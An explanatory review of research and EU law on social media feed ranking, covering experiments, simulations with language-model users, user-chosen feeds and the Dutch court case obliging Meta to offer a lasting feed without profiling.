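When X changed how it weighs replies for all its users at once, anyone who posts for attention had a reason to write differently. Experiments that move a few thousand readers to another feed don't give writers that reason, so they will miss most of the harm from ranking if it comes from changes in what people write and share.

### When one person's feed affects another's

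Researchers can treat an experiment's result as the effect of changing everybody's feed only if they assume that each participant's outcome does not depend on which feed other people have. Statisticians call this assumption "no interference". It holds for a headache pill, because a neighbour's pill does nothing for your headache, but fails for a vaccine, because unvaccinated people are less likely to catch the disease once everyone around them is vaccinated.

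*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that feed experiments break the assumption that participants are unaffected by other users' feeds. A participant with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through their ranked feeds and reposted.

Changes in what people write can also make the effect on a whole platform differ from the effect on one user. Suppose writers have learned that angry posts get more attention, so 30% of their posts are angry, and ranking raises that to 50% of what readers see. A single user switched to a chronological feed would see about 30%. If the platform switched everyone, angry posts would get less attention, and writers would cut them to 15% of their posts.

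| Who switches | Angry posts written | Seen in ranked feed | Seen in chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the participants | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Everyone | 15% | | 15% |

An experiment would compare 50% with 30% and show a drop of 20 percentage points, while switching the whole platform would produce a drop of 35. The experiment correctly measures the effect on someone who switches alone. It doesn't capture the other 15 points because they come from writers changing their habits, which they won't do for a few participants.

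Effects that spread between users can be large. One Facebook experiment let users announce that they had voted and see how many others had. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, this produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw the feature and another 280,000 through their friends. The total was nearly six times the direct effect, so a study of only the people who saw the feature would have found less than a fifth of the extra votes. Cunningham suggested a multiplier of 10 or 20 for polarization, though his figure also allows for years of use.

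Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect interference to bias most estimates towards zero, but they also describe a case where individual experiments probably overstate the platform-wide effect. Experiments found that fact-checking notes reduce the sharing of misleading posts. But a model fitted to data from the 2020 American election predicted that X's Community Notes would barely reduce people's exposure to misinformation, because influential accounts spread a post widely before a note appears. Later observations confirmed that the notes came too late. A null result from an individual experiment therefore leaves the platform-wide effect unknown and doesn't imply that it is large.

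### A model of the Italian debate on Twitter

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) estimates a platform-wide effect with a statistical model, using retweets of Italian politicians, parties and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. It excludes accounts that were not active every month, which leaves 75 to 90 of these "leaders" and roughly 7,400 to 9,400 users who retweeted them in each month's data.

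The model has two stages. In the exposure stage, it estimates how many posts each user saw from how much the user retweeted the month before, then divides those views among the leaders:

chance of seeing a leader ∝ (leader's number of posts)^γ × (recommender's weight for that user and leader)

The weight is higher for leaders whom similar users retweeted. In the engagement stage, the user's chance of retweeting a post depends on the share of that leader's posts the user retweeted the month before. The researchers chose the model's six parameters, including γ, to match each month's retweets as closely as possible. In 54 of 55 months, the fitted model was more accurate than a forecast of no change from the previous month. The exception was March 2020, when the pandemic hit Italy.

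To simulate a chronological feed, they removed the recommender's weight and set γ to 1. They also limited each user's feed to leaders the user had retweeted the month before, because they had no lists of whom people followed:

chance of seeing a leader = leader's posts ÷ posts by all the leaders the user retweeted last month

Suppose a user retweeted a party nine times last month and a newspaper once, and the newspaper posts three times as often as the party. A ranked feed that learns from retweets would favour the party, while a chronological feed would give the newspaper three-quarters of the views.

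The researchers linked leaders whom the same users retweeted, then measured segregation using modularity, a score of how far the links fell into separate clusters. When all users switched to the chronological feed, modularity fell in every simulation, by 0.11 on average. Users also spread their retweets across the equivalent of about one more leader each and retweeted 1.5 fewer posts a month. When only 10% of users switched, modularity still fell in 86% of simulations.

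This is compatible with the experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X, which found no change in affective polarization. Those experiments measured people's reported feelings about the parties, while the model measures whether the same people retweet different leaders, and that overlap can grow without anyone feeling warmer towards the other side.

Pisani and colleagues present the fall in segregation as a collective effect that individual experiments are not designed to capture. They are right about the measure, but their model leaves out most of the ways users affect one another. Leaders post exactly as often as they did in reality, users respond independently of each other within a month, and no change carries over to the next month. The model therefore can't test whether writers would adapt, and such adaptation is the main reason to expect a larger effect on a whole platform.

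Some of the model's other assumptions may favour the chronological feed. Users in the model never retweet a leader they did not retweet the month before, so it cannot count any new leaders the recommender might introduce them to. They also view as many posts after the switch as before it, although a chronological feed cut time spent on Facebook by a fifth. The data do not record what anyone saw, so the division between exposure and engagement depends on the model's formulas. At least one study of real feeds points the other way. Efstratiou and colleagues found that American users' chronological feeds in 2023 were more sorted by politics than their ranked ones.

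The researchers also simulated a ranked feed that gave less weight to how often leaders post and to a user's most similar peers. Retweets rose by 3.8 per user, but the improvements in diversity and segregation were only about a tenth as large as with the chronological feed.

### A simulation with language-model users

In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, 500 users choose whom to follow as it runs, which users in the Italian model cannot do. The most popular user ended up with an average of 203 followers with the usual feed and 56 with the chronological one, although the average user still had about seven. The Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 if everyone has the same number and close to 1 if a few users have nearly all of them, fell from 0.83 to 0.51 with the chronological feed.

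Larooij and Törnberg suggest that strongly partisan users also became more prominent because extreme posts may stand out more when the posts around them are neutral. The correlation between partisanship and follower numbers was initially weak, at 0.11, so partisanship explained only about 1% of the variation in follower numbers. Even if the correlation doubled, partisanship would explain about 5%.

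| | Italian Twitter model | Language-model users |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked feed | Favours leaders whom similar users retweet | Half followed accounts, half popular posts by strangers |
| Chronological feed | Only leaders the user retweeted last month | Half followed accounts, half the newest posts by strangers |
| New connections | None | Users choose whom to follow |
| Separation into clusters | Falls | Does not fall |

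The two simulations can disagree because their chronological feeds replaced different kinds of ranking. In the Italian model, the chronological feed replaced a personalised system that steered people towards what similar users liked. Larooij and Törnberg's ranking promoted popular posts without matching them to each user's taste, so switching it off removed little that could have sorted people by politics. Their chronological version also changed only the five posts from strangers in each ten-post feed, whereas an ordinary chronological feed would show strangers' posts only as reposts.

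### How far to trust simulated users

Larooij and Törnberg also reviewed this kind of simulation in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) and concluded that researchers do too little to check it against reality. They warn that language models may make the problem worse, because it is hard to tell why a simulated user did something.

Small design choices in a simulation can greatly change its results. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, simulated 100 users who disagreed about regulating AI. Lengthening the feed from five posts to ten raised the share of interactions between users in the same camp from 54.2% to 56.8%. Starting with a network slightly more sorted by camp raised that share from 46% to 54%, turning a mostly mixed debate into a mostly like-minded one. In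 a separate game, changing a character description from prose to a bulleted list reduced cooperation by 76 percentage points with one language model but made almost no difference with another.

*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reports a similar problem. Its researchers rebuilt an earlier echo chamber simulation and reproduced the main result, but giving the simulated users a simpler memory weakened the echo chambers.

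Some evidence supports the use of simulated users. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), which has a co-author at Meta, describes a simulation in which 13,835 language-model users saw real posts from X. Adding verified news to their feeds increased their engagement with news, as it did in a comparable study of people, and the increase was similar relative to the amount of news added. But reacting to a post is a much simpler outcome than the shape of a network after thousands of decisions about whom to follow.

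Larooij and Törnberg found the same basic patterns with three language models, so the clusters are probably not specific to one model. But they report that check only for the ordinary feed. The chronological result comes from five runs with GPT-4o-mini and is better treated as a hypothesis about real platforms than as an estimate.

### When Facebook changed everyone's feed

Meta began testing a reduction in news and political content on Facebook in February 2021 and had extended it worldwide by July 2022. It added further limits in 2023 and dropped the policy in January 2025.

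Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, tracked 40 American news organisations through these changes. Users' reactions to their posts fell by 78%, although the organisations kept posting. Around the time Meta ended the policy, the average rose from about 630 reactions per post to about 1,190. This recovery makes it less likely that people had simply lost interest in news, but Donald Trump's return to office may account for some of the rise.

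The researchers used 21 pages belonging to shops, sports leagues and other non-news organisations as a comparison group, and reactions to these pages rose over the same period. This comparison also suffers from interference, because a feed that shows less news has more room for posts from other pages. The gap between the two groups therefore overstates the policy's effect on news, but the 78% fall does not depend on that gap.

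Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They obtained lists of the pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed and collected 193 million posts from a sample of those pages and groups. After the 2021 change, the number of political posts was only 0.4% to 0.6% lower than their model predicted, and politics made up about the same share of posts as before. They conclude that the change probably had a negligible effect on how much politics users felt they saw.

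But they counted what pages and groups published, not what Facebook showed people. Together, the two studies suggest that Facebook greatly reduced the audience for news while publishers kept posting about as much as before. This is some evidence that writers don't quickly change how much they post when the ranking changes, though a count of posts can't show whether their tone changed.

Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" may have had more influence on writers. Zaman and colleagues estimate that within a year it raised the political share of posts by 15.5% in relative terms, while the number of political posts barely changed. Non-political posts must therefore have become scarcer, and if politics started at 18% of posts, the average for the whole study period, there were about a sixth fewer of them than expected. The researchers had no comparable platform without the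 change, so other events may explain part of this.

None of these changes made the feed chronological, and neither team surveyed users about their attitudes.

### What happens when people leave

Deactivation experiments remove the whole platform instead of just changing the feed. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the election. Deactivation had close to zero effect on affective and issue polarization. People who deactivated participated less in politics, mainly online. Those who deactivated Facebook also seemed to know less about general news, though they may have believed less misinformation.

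The result puts an upper limit on how much a person's own use of Facebook could have added to polarization over those six weeks, but not on the platform's total influence. People who deactivate still talk to friends who use Facebook and still hear from politicians who campaign on it.

As with the feed experiments, a few weeks may also be too short to undo years of use. Matthew Gentzkow, who co-led the deactivation study, thinks the platforms may have contributed to polarization in the past, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. In the earlier experiment, people who left Facebook in 2018 became less polarized, which suggests that the timing of a study matters too.

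### What a chronological feed rewards

If a whole platform became chronological, writers would have more reason to post often. In Pisani and colleagues' formula for a chronological feed, an account's share of a user's views equals its share of the posts. In the ranked feed they fitted to Italian Twitter, posting more also brought more views, but less than proportionally.

Suppose a user follows five accounts that each post ten times a day, and each gets 20% of the user's attention. If one account doubles its output, its share rises to 33%. If the other four do the same, every account is back at 20% and the user has 100 posts to get through instead of 50. An experiment on one account would show that posting twice as often increases its share of attention by two-thirds, but if every account posted twice as often, none would gain.

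Chronological feeds favour organisations with the staff or software to post around the clock. This may be one reason news organisations made up a larger share of the chronological feeds than of the recommender feeds in the 2023 X experiment. A post published just before people open the app also appears near the top. X's ranking limits repeated posts by the same author, whereas users of a chronological feed have to unfollow or mute accounts that post too much.

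Chronological ordering would also remove some, but not all, of the reward for anger. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite research by Frimer and others, who found that incivility in American politicians' tweets rose by 23% and attributed this partly to the positive feedback that uncivil tweets received. In a chronological feed, likes would no longer move a tweet up the feed, but politicians would still see the likes, and followers could still repost the tweet.

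### An experiment that could settle the question

An experiment can capture these reactions only if it switches the feeds of writers and readers together. Researchers can do this by dividing users into groups who mostly interact with each other and giving each group a single type of feed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that platforms have long tested their own products this way, while the 2020 Meta project assigned people individually. Grouping would capture reposting among friends, but not the behaviour of national politicians, who have followers in every group.

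Switching whole regions or countries would give local politicians and newspapers an audience that mostly uses one type of feed, but there are few countries to compare. Suppose affective polarization typically drifts by 3 degrees a year in each place for unrelated reasons. With 20 countries, half of them switched, researchers could reliably detect only effects of nearly 4 degrees or more. With 400 towns, they could detect an effect of 0.8 degrees, but townspeople follow many accounts from elsewhere, so the old ranking would still influence what they see.

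The experiment should also vary how many people switch, for example none in some regions, 10% or half in others, and everyone in the rest. It would be especially informative to study people who kept the ranked feed in a region where half had switched, because any change in what they saw would have to come from other people's behaviour. The experiment would need to run for a year or more, include people new to the platform, and record what politicians and newspapers posted as well as what users thought.

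Outside researchers can't run platform-wide experiments on Facebook or X without the company's help. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes using open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can change feeds and moderation tools. But politicians are unlikely to change how they write because of an experiment on a small platform. National laws can also serve as natural experiments. Australia's rules on social media are an early candidate, but countries that pass such laws may differ in other ways from those that don't.

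If much of ranking's influence reaches people through writers and friends, the effect on each person who switches feeds should grow as more people around them switch, and politicians' posts should change as well. If people's own choices matter most, the effect on each person who switches should be about the same whether 10% of people in their region have switched or everyone has.

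## Feeds that users choose or configure

Some researchers and campaigners think that no single ordering suits everyone and that users should choose their own feeds instead of having one chosen for the whole platform. In *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026), Renée DiResta of Georgetown University and Jonathan Stray, who led The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, argue that "there is no value-free algorithm in the first place". Even chronological ordering favours frequent posters. Tech and Social Cohesion (2026), in *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed*, objects that public debate still tends to be limited to ranking or chronology, when people could have many more options.

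Users can currently get four forms of choice:

| Form | What the user does | Who sets the ranking rules | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tab | Opens another view each time | The platform | Facebook's Feeds tab |
| Lasting default | Changes a setting once | The platform | Facebook and Instagram in the Netherlands |
| Third-party feed or ranking tool | Picks an outsider's rules, or adjusts them | An outside developer | Bluesky's custom feeds |
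| Instructions to the recommender | Taps or types requests | The platform, guided by the user | Facebook's "Your Algorithm" |

### Tabs and defaults

Facebook's Feeds tab leaves out "Suggested for You" posts, according to The Morung Express' *New EU law lets social media users opt out*, but the app still opens on the recommender feed. Someone who opens the app ten times a day would have to switch feeds 3,650 times a year, unless the app saved their choice. Meta now remembers the choice for users in the Netherlands because a Dutch court ordered it to, as Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* reports.

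Users can also find a separate tab pointless. People interviewed for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) seldom browsed the "Follow" page because posts from the accounts they followed already appeared among their recommendations. They followed accounts partly to influence what the recommender showed them.

### Custom feeds and middleware

Bluesky has let outsiders build feeds for its users since 2023. Users pin the feeds they like and swipe between them. When someone opens one, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to the feed's own server, which returns a ranked list of posts, according to *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a custom feed of academic papers.

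The rules behind that list can be very simple. In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) counted 88,302 custom feeds by 41,955 people and interviewed 24 feed makers. Most of those makers used keyword matching, which collects every post containing a chosen word or hashtag. Some used lists of approved accounts, for example to limit a news feed to vetted organisations. One maker built a feed that recommends posts to each user based on the accounts that user follows. Only this last kind involves profiling, so not every custom feed is a recommender feed.

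Zhou and colleagues describe custom feeds as the first large-scale example of middleware for recommendations. Under the middleware proposal, a civil rights group might offer one way of ranking a platform's posts and a news outlet another, and users would choose between them. Where a platform does not open its system, developers have to rearrange posts after the platform has delivered them, so their tools can't show anything that the platform's own recommender left out. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions one such tool, by Kolluri and colleagues, that lets users re-rank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness.

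MySky, a feed that Stray and DiResta built on Bluesky, gives users sliders for most stages of ranking. One group sets the mix of posts from followed accounts, posts those accounts liked, posts from familiar authors and topics, and posts popular across the network. Another sets the weight given to predicted engagement and to "constructive" qualities such as reasoning and curiosity. The two have equal weight by default, according to AT Protocol's *MySky*.

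Suppose an attack on a politician scores 0.9 for engagement and 0.1 for constructiveness, while a reasoned criticism scores 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, the criticism ranks higher, with 0.60 against 0.50. If the user changes the weights to 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, the attack ranks higher, with 0.74 against 0.54.

Much of the power over feeds on Bluesky remains with a few providers, although advocates hope that middleware will spread it more widely. One tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85% of custom feeds in 2024. Bluesky's own Discover feed drew on clicks and views that outside developers could not see, although the company has begun to share some of this data. The most-liked custom feed is now a personalised one called "For You".

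Independent feeds can also favour established accounts. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compared 64,853 sets of posts with identical text across 250 custom feeds. In a third of the sets, a feed showed one copy and left out another. Posts from accounts the feed had never shown before tended to rank lower, much as newcomers' posts do on centralised platforms.

### Giving the recommender instructions

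In October 2026, Facebook began offering "Your Algorithm", a feature that lets users add or remove the topics its recommender associates with them, or type a request in plain language (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). It covers the main feed and Reels, Facebook's short videos. When someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about it.

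Users' instructions to a feed sometimes expire. Facebook's 2022 forerunners of those two buttons changed the ranking of similar posts only temporarily, according to Popular Science's *You can now tell Facebook to stop feeding you posts you hate*. Threads, another Meta platform, lets users choose whether a request lasts one, three or seven days, as Syzov (2026) explains in InternetUA's *The next step in the evolution of social networks*.

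A request also has to compete with the platform's own predictions. In *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), Meta engineers describe a system that keeps a written profile of what each user has asked for. A language model scores how well each candidate post fits the profile. The system removes posts that fit very badly and sorts the rest by this formula:

final score = α × fit with the user's requests + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

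Suppose a user has asked for less politics, α is 0.5, and the system removes only posts with a fit below −0.5. A political post with a fit of −0.4 and predicted engagement of 0.9 stays in the feed and scores 0.25. It ranks above a cooking video with a neutral fit of 0 and predicted engagement of 0.4, which scores 0.20. The company sets both α and the cut-off.

Xu and colleagues tested the system on randomly chosen adults in the United States and Canada over several months. People marked posts as disliked 2.74% less often and dismissed posts 1.70% less often. Another group got the new feedback options without the re-ranking and showed no significant drop in either rate, so the controls seem to have worked by changing the feed. The test allowed only one-tap options, so it doesn't show how well typed requests work. It measured satisfaction and interests but not political variety.

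### How many people use the controls

Instagram brought its own version of "Your Algorithm" to the main feed in June 2026. Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* predicted that "people won't use it", and the available figures mostly support this prediction.

Bluesky does not reveal which feeds people pin, so Zhou and colleagues counted likes as a substitute for subscriptions. About 44% of custom feeds had no likes. The rest had a median of three, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. Custom feeds had 1.3 million likes in total, so even if each came from a different person, at most about 4% of the 33 million accounts they found had liked one. Real use could be higher, because people can read a feed without liking it. MySky, for instance, had over 60,000 daily users by September 2026.

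People also forget about controls they have. *Compass* (2026) tested a prototype that monitors a short-video feed and keeps adjusting it to the user's preferences. People in the comparison group had to adjust their feeds by hand and did so fewer than two times on average, even though their feeds matched their preferences less well. The Compass users rated their control over their feeds higher (5.28 against 4.19), although software made more of the adjustments.

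The lowest adoption figures are for safety features such as screen-time limits. In *Measuring Risk*, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) used company documents from American lawsuits to show that often fewer than 2% of minors adopted them. These features restrict use rather than reorder posts, so teenagers may have had less reason to want them. The companies' design decisions may also have kept the tools weak. TikTok's leadership initially required that new screen-time tools reduce usage by no more than 5%.

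In the 2023 experiment on X, 24% of participants were already using the chronological feed, which suggests that uptake is higher when the option is a simple tab. These participants differed from the others in education and in how often they used X, so comparing what the two groups saw would not show the effect of choosing a feed.

Little is known about how long people keep a feed setting. In August 2025, the European Commission invited bids for research on how often users switch to a feed without profiling or change other recommendation settings, according to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026).

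### Whether choice widens or narrows exposure

Researchers could measure how choice affects exposure by offering feed controls to a random half of a platform's users and comparing the two halves. Low uptake would make the average effect small. If 4% of users adopted a tool that raised the share of opposing views in their feeds by ten percentage points, the platform-wide average would rise by only 0.4 points.

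Bluesky lets users choose their feeds, but studies of the platform give less direct evidence because they don't isolate the effect of that choice. In *Bluesky*, Quelle and Bovet (2024) found that users mostly shared news from left-centre sources. *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025) examined ten political topics and found strong polarization, but the opposing sides were consistently unequal in size, often by a wide margin. The paper suggests that people with opposing views may be separating onto different platforms.

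Custom feeds probably didn't cause much of this imbalance. Quelle and Bovet found that few people had adopted them, and Bluesky's default at the time was a chronological feed. The politics of the people who joined is a likelier explanation. Users also choose which platform to join, and that choice may narrow their exposure more than choosing a feed within it.

Take an invented left-leaning user who reads 100 political posts a day:

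| What the user reads | Posts from the right |
|---|---|
| The platform's recommender feed | 30 |
| Half from that feed, half from a custom feed of approved left-wing accounts | 15 |
| Only the custom feed of left-wing accounts | 0 |
| A keyword feed about immigration, where 90% of posts on the subject come from the left | 10 |

The feed of left-wing accounts is an example of selective exposure because the user chose it for its politics. Its contributors might still quote right-wing posts to mock them, which would show the user only the worst of the other side. The keyword feed has no political rule, but it reflects the platform's political imbalance.

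A personalised custom feed could create a filter bubble that the user did not choose. For example, someone might pick a feed for its football coverage, and it might gradually stop showing them political posts they disagree with.

People also do not reliably ask for variety when they can. Milli and colleagues found that ranking tweets by users' stated preferences removed many that came from the other political side. In *Beyond Centralization* (2026), people testing a recommender with user controls clicked more often on its standard recommendations than on a more diverse selection. The paper concludes that diversity works best as an option. But Levy's Facebook experiment found that some people will subscribe to news from the other side when offered it, so how a platform presents options may matter as much as which options it offers.

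### Burden, privacy and self-isolation

One objection to giving users a choice is that it gives them more work. Interviewees in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) thought that casual users might avoid controls that were hidden, time-consuming or hard to understand. Some suggested a quick switch inside the feed. Users can also delegate the work by picking a feed from someone they trust.

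Delegation moves the burden to feed makers, who are mostly unpaid. Zhou and colleagues spoke to the developer of a tool that hosts thousands of feeds. The tool's roughly 150 donors no longer covered its server costs. The maker of one of Bluesky's largest news feeds earned only $2,000 to $3,000 from advertising in a year. More ambitious systems cost more, and Stray puts the cost of running MySky's full system at thousands of dollars a month.

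Feed controls can be useful to the people who want them even when few people use them. But every app opens on a default feed, and if most people never change it, the company that picks the default still decides what most people see. Which default is best therefore still matters, even when users have more choice.

Middleware also gives personal data to more organisations. Because Bluesky sends an identifier with each request, a feed's operator can learn who opens the feed and when, which could be sensitive if the feed is about abortion or a persecuted religion. Zhou and colleagues suggest giving feed makers anonymous totals, such as how many readers clicked each post and how many scrolled past it. These totals would help a maker improve a feed for its readers as a group, but would not be enough to personalise it.

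People might use feed controls to shut out their opponents. Defenders of choice can reply that people already do this when they decide whom to follow, and that a setting is easier to notice and reverse than an algorithm's hidden prediction. They can also argue that control over what one reads is valuable even if it doesn't lead to more varied reading. The Dutch court that ruled against Meta reasoned similarly, treating users' autonomy in choosing a recommendation system as fundamental to their freedom to gather information.

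The autonomy argument conflicts with Sunstein's ideal of citizens who come across material they did not choose. Autonomy also requires more than the option of a second feed, because people have little control if they can pick only between two feeds designed by the same company and can't tell what either leaves out. If people do understand their options, respecting their autonomy means letting them choose the engagement-ranked feed.

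## European Union rules on feeds without profiling

Since 2023, the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, has entitled users of the largest platforms to a feed without profiling. Under the Act, platforms can design this feed themselves, and users have to find it and switch it on. A Dutch court ruled in October 2025 that Facebook and Instagram had made this too hard. The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, has focused more on compulsive use than on public debate.

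### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 27 requires online platforms in general to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options for changing them. Under the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the description must include the criteria that matter most in deciding what a user sees and the reasons for their relative importance. It need not list every parameter, according to Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*. A platform could probably comply by explaining that replies count for more than likes, without publishing the weights.

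If a platform offers several ways of ordering posts, Article 27(3) also requires a control that lets users select and change their preferred option at any time. The control must be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the app where the ranking happens. This duty doesn't affect a small platform that offers only a single feed.

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to provide "at least one option for each of their recommender systems" that does not use profiling. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains that the Commission designates platforms as very large if 10% of the EU population visits them monthly. The Commission added Reddit in August 2026, two months before Reddit introduced its "For You" feed, so Reddit will need to offer an alternative to that feed without profiling.

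In *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025), Amazon asked the EU's General Court to annul the company's designation or, failing that, the duty to offer an option without profiling. Peers reports that Amazon lost and has appealed.

Very large platforms must also assess the risks their services create, including "actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". According to the text in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, they must consider how the design of their recommenders affects those risks. They must then reduce the risks and pay for independent audits.

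The Act does not define civic discourse or specify how to measure damage to it. An assessor might find little wrong with X's 2023 recommender feed when checking only for filter bubbles, but see a serious risk when looking for political influence. The platform makes the initial assessment, so it also chooses the measure.

### What Article 38 leaves open

Article 38, as Prighter reproduces it, does not mention time or order, although many people describe it as a right to a chronological feed. Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) is a typical headline, but the court's own wording was "chronological or otherwise non-profiling-based".

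A platform could satisfy Article 38 with a national list of the day's most-liked posts, because such a list does not use profiling, though it might show the same angry post to a whole country. A feed sorted by time would not satisfy the article if the platform used profiling to select the posts.

Article 38 doesn't require platforms to make the feed without profiling their default. An app can open on its profiling-based feed for everyone who has not chosen otherwise, and most people seldom change such settings. The article also doesn't require the alternative to be politically varied or to contain only posts from followed accounts.

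It is not entirely clear what counts as profiling. In a March 2026 complaint against YouTube, EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, describes a feed without profiling as one whose content and order do not depend on the collection, processing and automated analysis of personal data. In a complaint against Meta, Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights group, refers instead to the user's online behaviour. Following an account is online behaviour, and a list of followed accounts is personal data, so a very literal reading of either description could rule out an ordinary chronological feed.

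Article 38 of the Digital Services Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A feed that only fetches new posts from a list of accounts does not do this. A Dutch court accepted Instagram's "Following" feed as an alternative to "For You".

### Bits of Freedom against Meta

*Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* (Golunova, 2025) reports that the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom and other European organisations complained about Meta to the Irish regulator in April 2025. Talks with Meta that August failed. On 8 September, seven weeks before a national election, Bits of Freedom started a fast-track case in Amsterdam.

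Bits of Freedom set out its claim in *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), a summary for the Dutch register of collective actions. Meta had offered a chronological alternative since March 2022, but Instagram users on Android saw only the Instagram logo, with no sign that it opened a menu. Facebook users had to go to a separate menu. Both apps returned to the recommender feed after a restart, and users had to go back to that feed to reach functions such as direct messages. Bits of Freedom argued that X, Bluesky and LinkedIn already showed that a lasting setting was easy to build.

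Bits of Freedom also argued that feeds based on profiling encourage echo chambers and polarization, and that Meta's conduct had directly caused such harm. The 2020 experiment on Facebook lends this argument little support. But the court could rule for Bits of Freedom without deciding whether Meta's feeds polarize people, because the duties in Articles 27 and 38 don't depend on that.

On 2 October 2025, the judge went through the apps screen by screen. CADE Project's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* gives these findings on how easily users could reach an option without profiling:

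| Screen | Instagram | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Acceptable on iPhone and the web, but hidden behind the logo on Android | Not acceptable, because users had to go through a menu |
| Comments | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Reels (short videos) | Not acceptable, because the switch was hidden or appeared only after swiping | Not acceptable, because there was no such option |

The judge did not accept a search page as a substitute for a Reels feed without profiling. Article 38 applies to each recommender system, so Reels needed its own option without profiling even though the main feed had one.

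Meta had two weeks to put the option on the screens that lacked it, and to keep each user's choice when they moved around the app or restarted it. If it failed to do so, it would have to pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The judge refused other requests, including one for labels telling users that a feed was "Profiled". The order covered only users in the Netherlands.

Meta had told the judge that the changes would take six to twelve months and that any order should lapse after the election, which was less than four weeks away. Fabbri points out that if the judge accepted both arguments, Meta would never have to comply.

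### Why a resetting choice broke the rules

The ruling on hidden controls follows closely from the words "directly and easily accessible". The ruling on resets needed more interpretation, because Article 27(3) doesn't expressly require a platform to save anything.

The judge reasoned that a preference lasts until the person changes it. Someone who switches to a feed without profiling does so deliberately, but does not decide to switch back by opening the comments or closing the app, so Meta, not the user, reversed the choice. Anyone who wanted the feed without profiling had to keep selecting it during normal use.

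The judge thought this was likely to cause "choice fatigue", in which people give up on a decision because they have to make it so often. Article 25 of the Act prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to decide freely. The Act's preamble calls such designs "dark patterns" and includes those that distort choices "either on purpose or in effect", as DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) notes. A court therefore doesn't have to establish that a company intended this effect.

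DLA Piper concludes that smaller platforms with more than one feed should also expect to save users' choices, even though they don't have to offer a feed without profiling. The judge did not decide whether Meta could make its feed without profiling less convenient by leaving out direct messages, because Bits of Freedom had not made a specific request about this. A platform might therefore still discourage people from using such a feed, even if it is easy to find and stays on.

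Lawyers also disagree about whether a private group can bring such a case. Meta said that the issue was for the Commission and European regulators, not national courts. Fabbri calls that argument legally unsound and includes private lawsuits among the ways to enforce the Act. Peers writes that case law has not yet clarified the point. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the ruling did not create a stricter national standard and that the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision on what the Act means.

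### The appeal and the compliance check

Meta appealed and asked for more time. The day before the election, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended the order until 31 December (*ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2025:2886*, 2025). Meta had argued that the changes affected the core of its systems and needed testing and approval from Apple and Google. The court accepted that a temporary fix would save little time and carry greater risks. The old design was therefore still in place when the Dutch voted, although the election had been one of the main reasons for the fast-track case.

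Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026 but kept about 4% of users on the old version until mid-March while it dealt with bugs. According to Bits of Freedom, Facebook has about 9.9 million Dutch users and Instagram about 8.2 million. If the 4% applied equally to Dutch users of both platforms, about 400,000 Facebook users and 330,000 Instagram users had to wait for the changes.

Shortly before the appeal hearing, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the Act. It still disagreed with the finding and said it would contest it in a full trial. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's judgment of 10 March, *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), therefore dealt mostly with urgency and penalties. It left the original order in place, but no second court has endorsed the first judge's reading of Articles 27 and 38.

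The appeal judges doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million because they thought the old limit gave Meta too little incentive to comply. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new limit after 100 days instead of 50. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The judges also rejected Bits of Freedom's complaint about the small "v" beside "For You" on iPhones, which they considered a familiar sign for a dropdown menu.

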